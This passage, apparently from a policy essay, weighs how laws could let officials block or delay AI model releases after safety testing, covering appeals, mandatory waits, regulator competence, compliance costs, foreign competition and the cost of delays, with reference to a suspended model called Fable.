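The bill would require testing, but it does not set a score that a model has to reach. Heron's company could hand over the model, cooperate fully, learn that officials had also found the hospital attack, and still launch. The minimum fine is also small for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, or about $137 million a day. For the tests to block a launch, Congress would have to specify which results rule out a release and who decides whether a model has produced them.

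The law would also have to specify what happens while a company appeals. If Heron stays on the market until a court rules, the government's finding is only advisory for months. If Heron is withdrawn immediately, a mistaken order does as much damage as a correct one. A fair compromise would let officials stop a release immediately for a short period, require them to give the company their evidence within days, and end the order automatically unless an independent panel renewed it. Anthropic received only verbal evidence about Fable, and would have received more under such a law.

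Dario Amodei wants the law to require a wait before a new model helps build the next one, which would remove the advantage a careless competitor gains by not waiting. This would not directly delay releases to customers, but legislators could require a wait there too. In Europe, for example, companies could send the AI Office their model report two weeks before the launch instead of on the day. Officials would then have a chance to find a weak argument while the company could still act on it.

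### The objections

One objection is that governments don't know enough to make these decisions. The Fable case supports this objection if Anthropic is right that officials withdrew a popular model over something that much weaker models could do. A regulator can also approve a dangerous model because its staff don't understand the tests. But competence depends partly on money and recruitment. The experts who drafted the European code point out that Britain's AI Security Institute hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by offering high pay and recruiting quickly. A regulator also needs less expertise if the company has to prove that its model is safe, because officials then only have to find gaps in the company's argument.

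Compliance costs could also protect the largest developers from smaller competitors. Legislators can limit this problem by exempting smaller companies, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. The European drafters assumed that the Code's safety rules would cover only about five to 15 companies, and urged the Commission to raise the training threshold before it covered hundreds of models. But a small, exempt company could one day build a very dangerous model. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this, but a company would have to test its model before knowing whether the rules apply.

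Foreign competition is a harder problem. While Fable was unavailable, investors and technology leaders warned that Chinese developers were gaining time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK. Anthropic's tests suggest that the suspension didn't keep the ability in question from attackers, since Kimi K2.7 had it too. A country can apply its rules to every model sold there, wherever the developer is based, as the European Union does, but it cannot easily stop people from downloading a foreign model's weights. Foreign competition is the strongest argument against blocking a model when a foreign rival already offers the same dangerous ability, and a much weaker one when the blocked model is the only one that has it.

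Finally, blocking releases delays useful models. Anthropic's partners, who were using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems, lost access to it for two weeks. The total delay depends on which rule a government chooses. In the earlier invented example, 900 of 1,000 models were sound, and the test wrongly flagged 45 of them. Making every model wait two weeks would delay the sound ones by a total of 1,800 weeks. Holding back only the flagged models, for ten weeks each, would reduce that total to 450 weeks.

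The second rule would also hold back 80 of the 100 faulty models until their developers repaired them. The two-week wait would not stop any of them unless someone tested them during that time and had the power to extend the wait.
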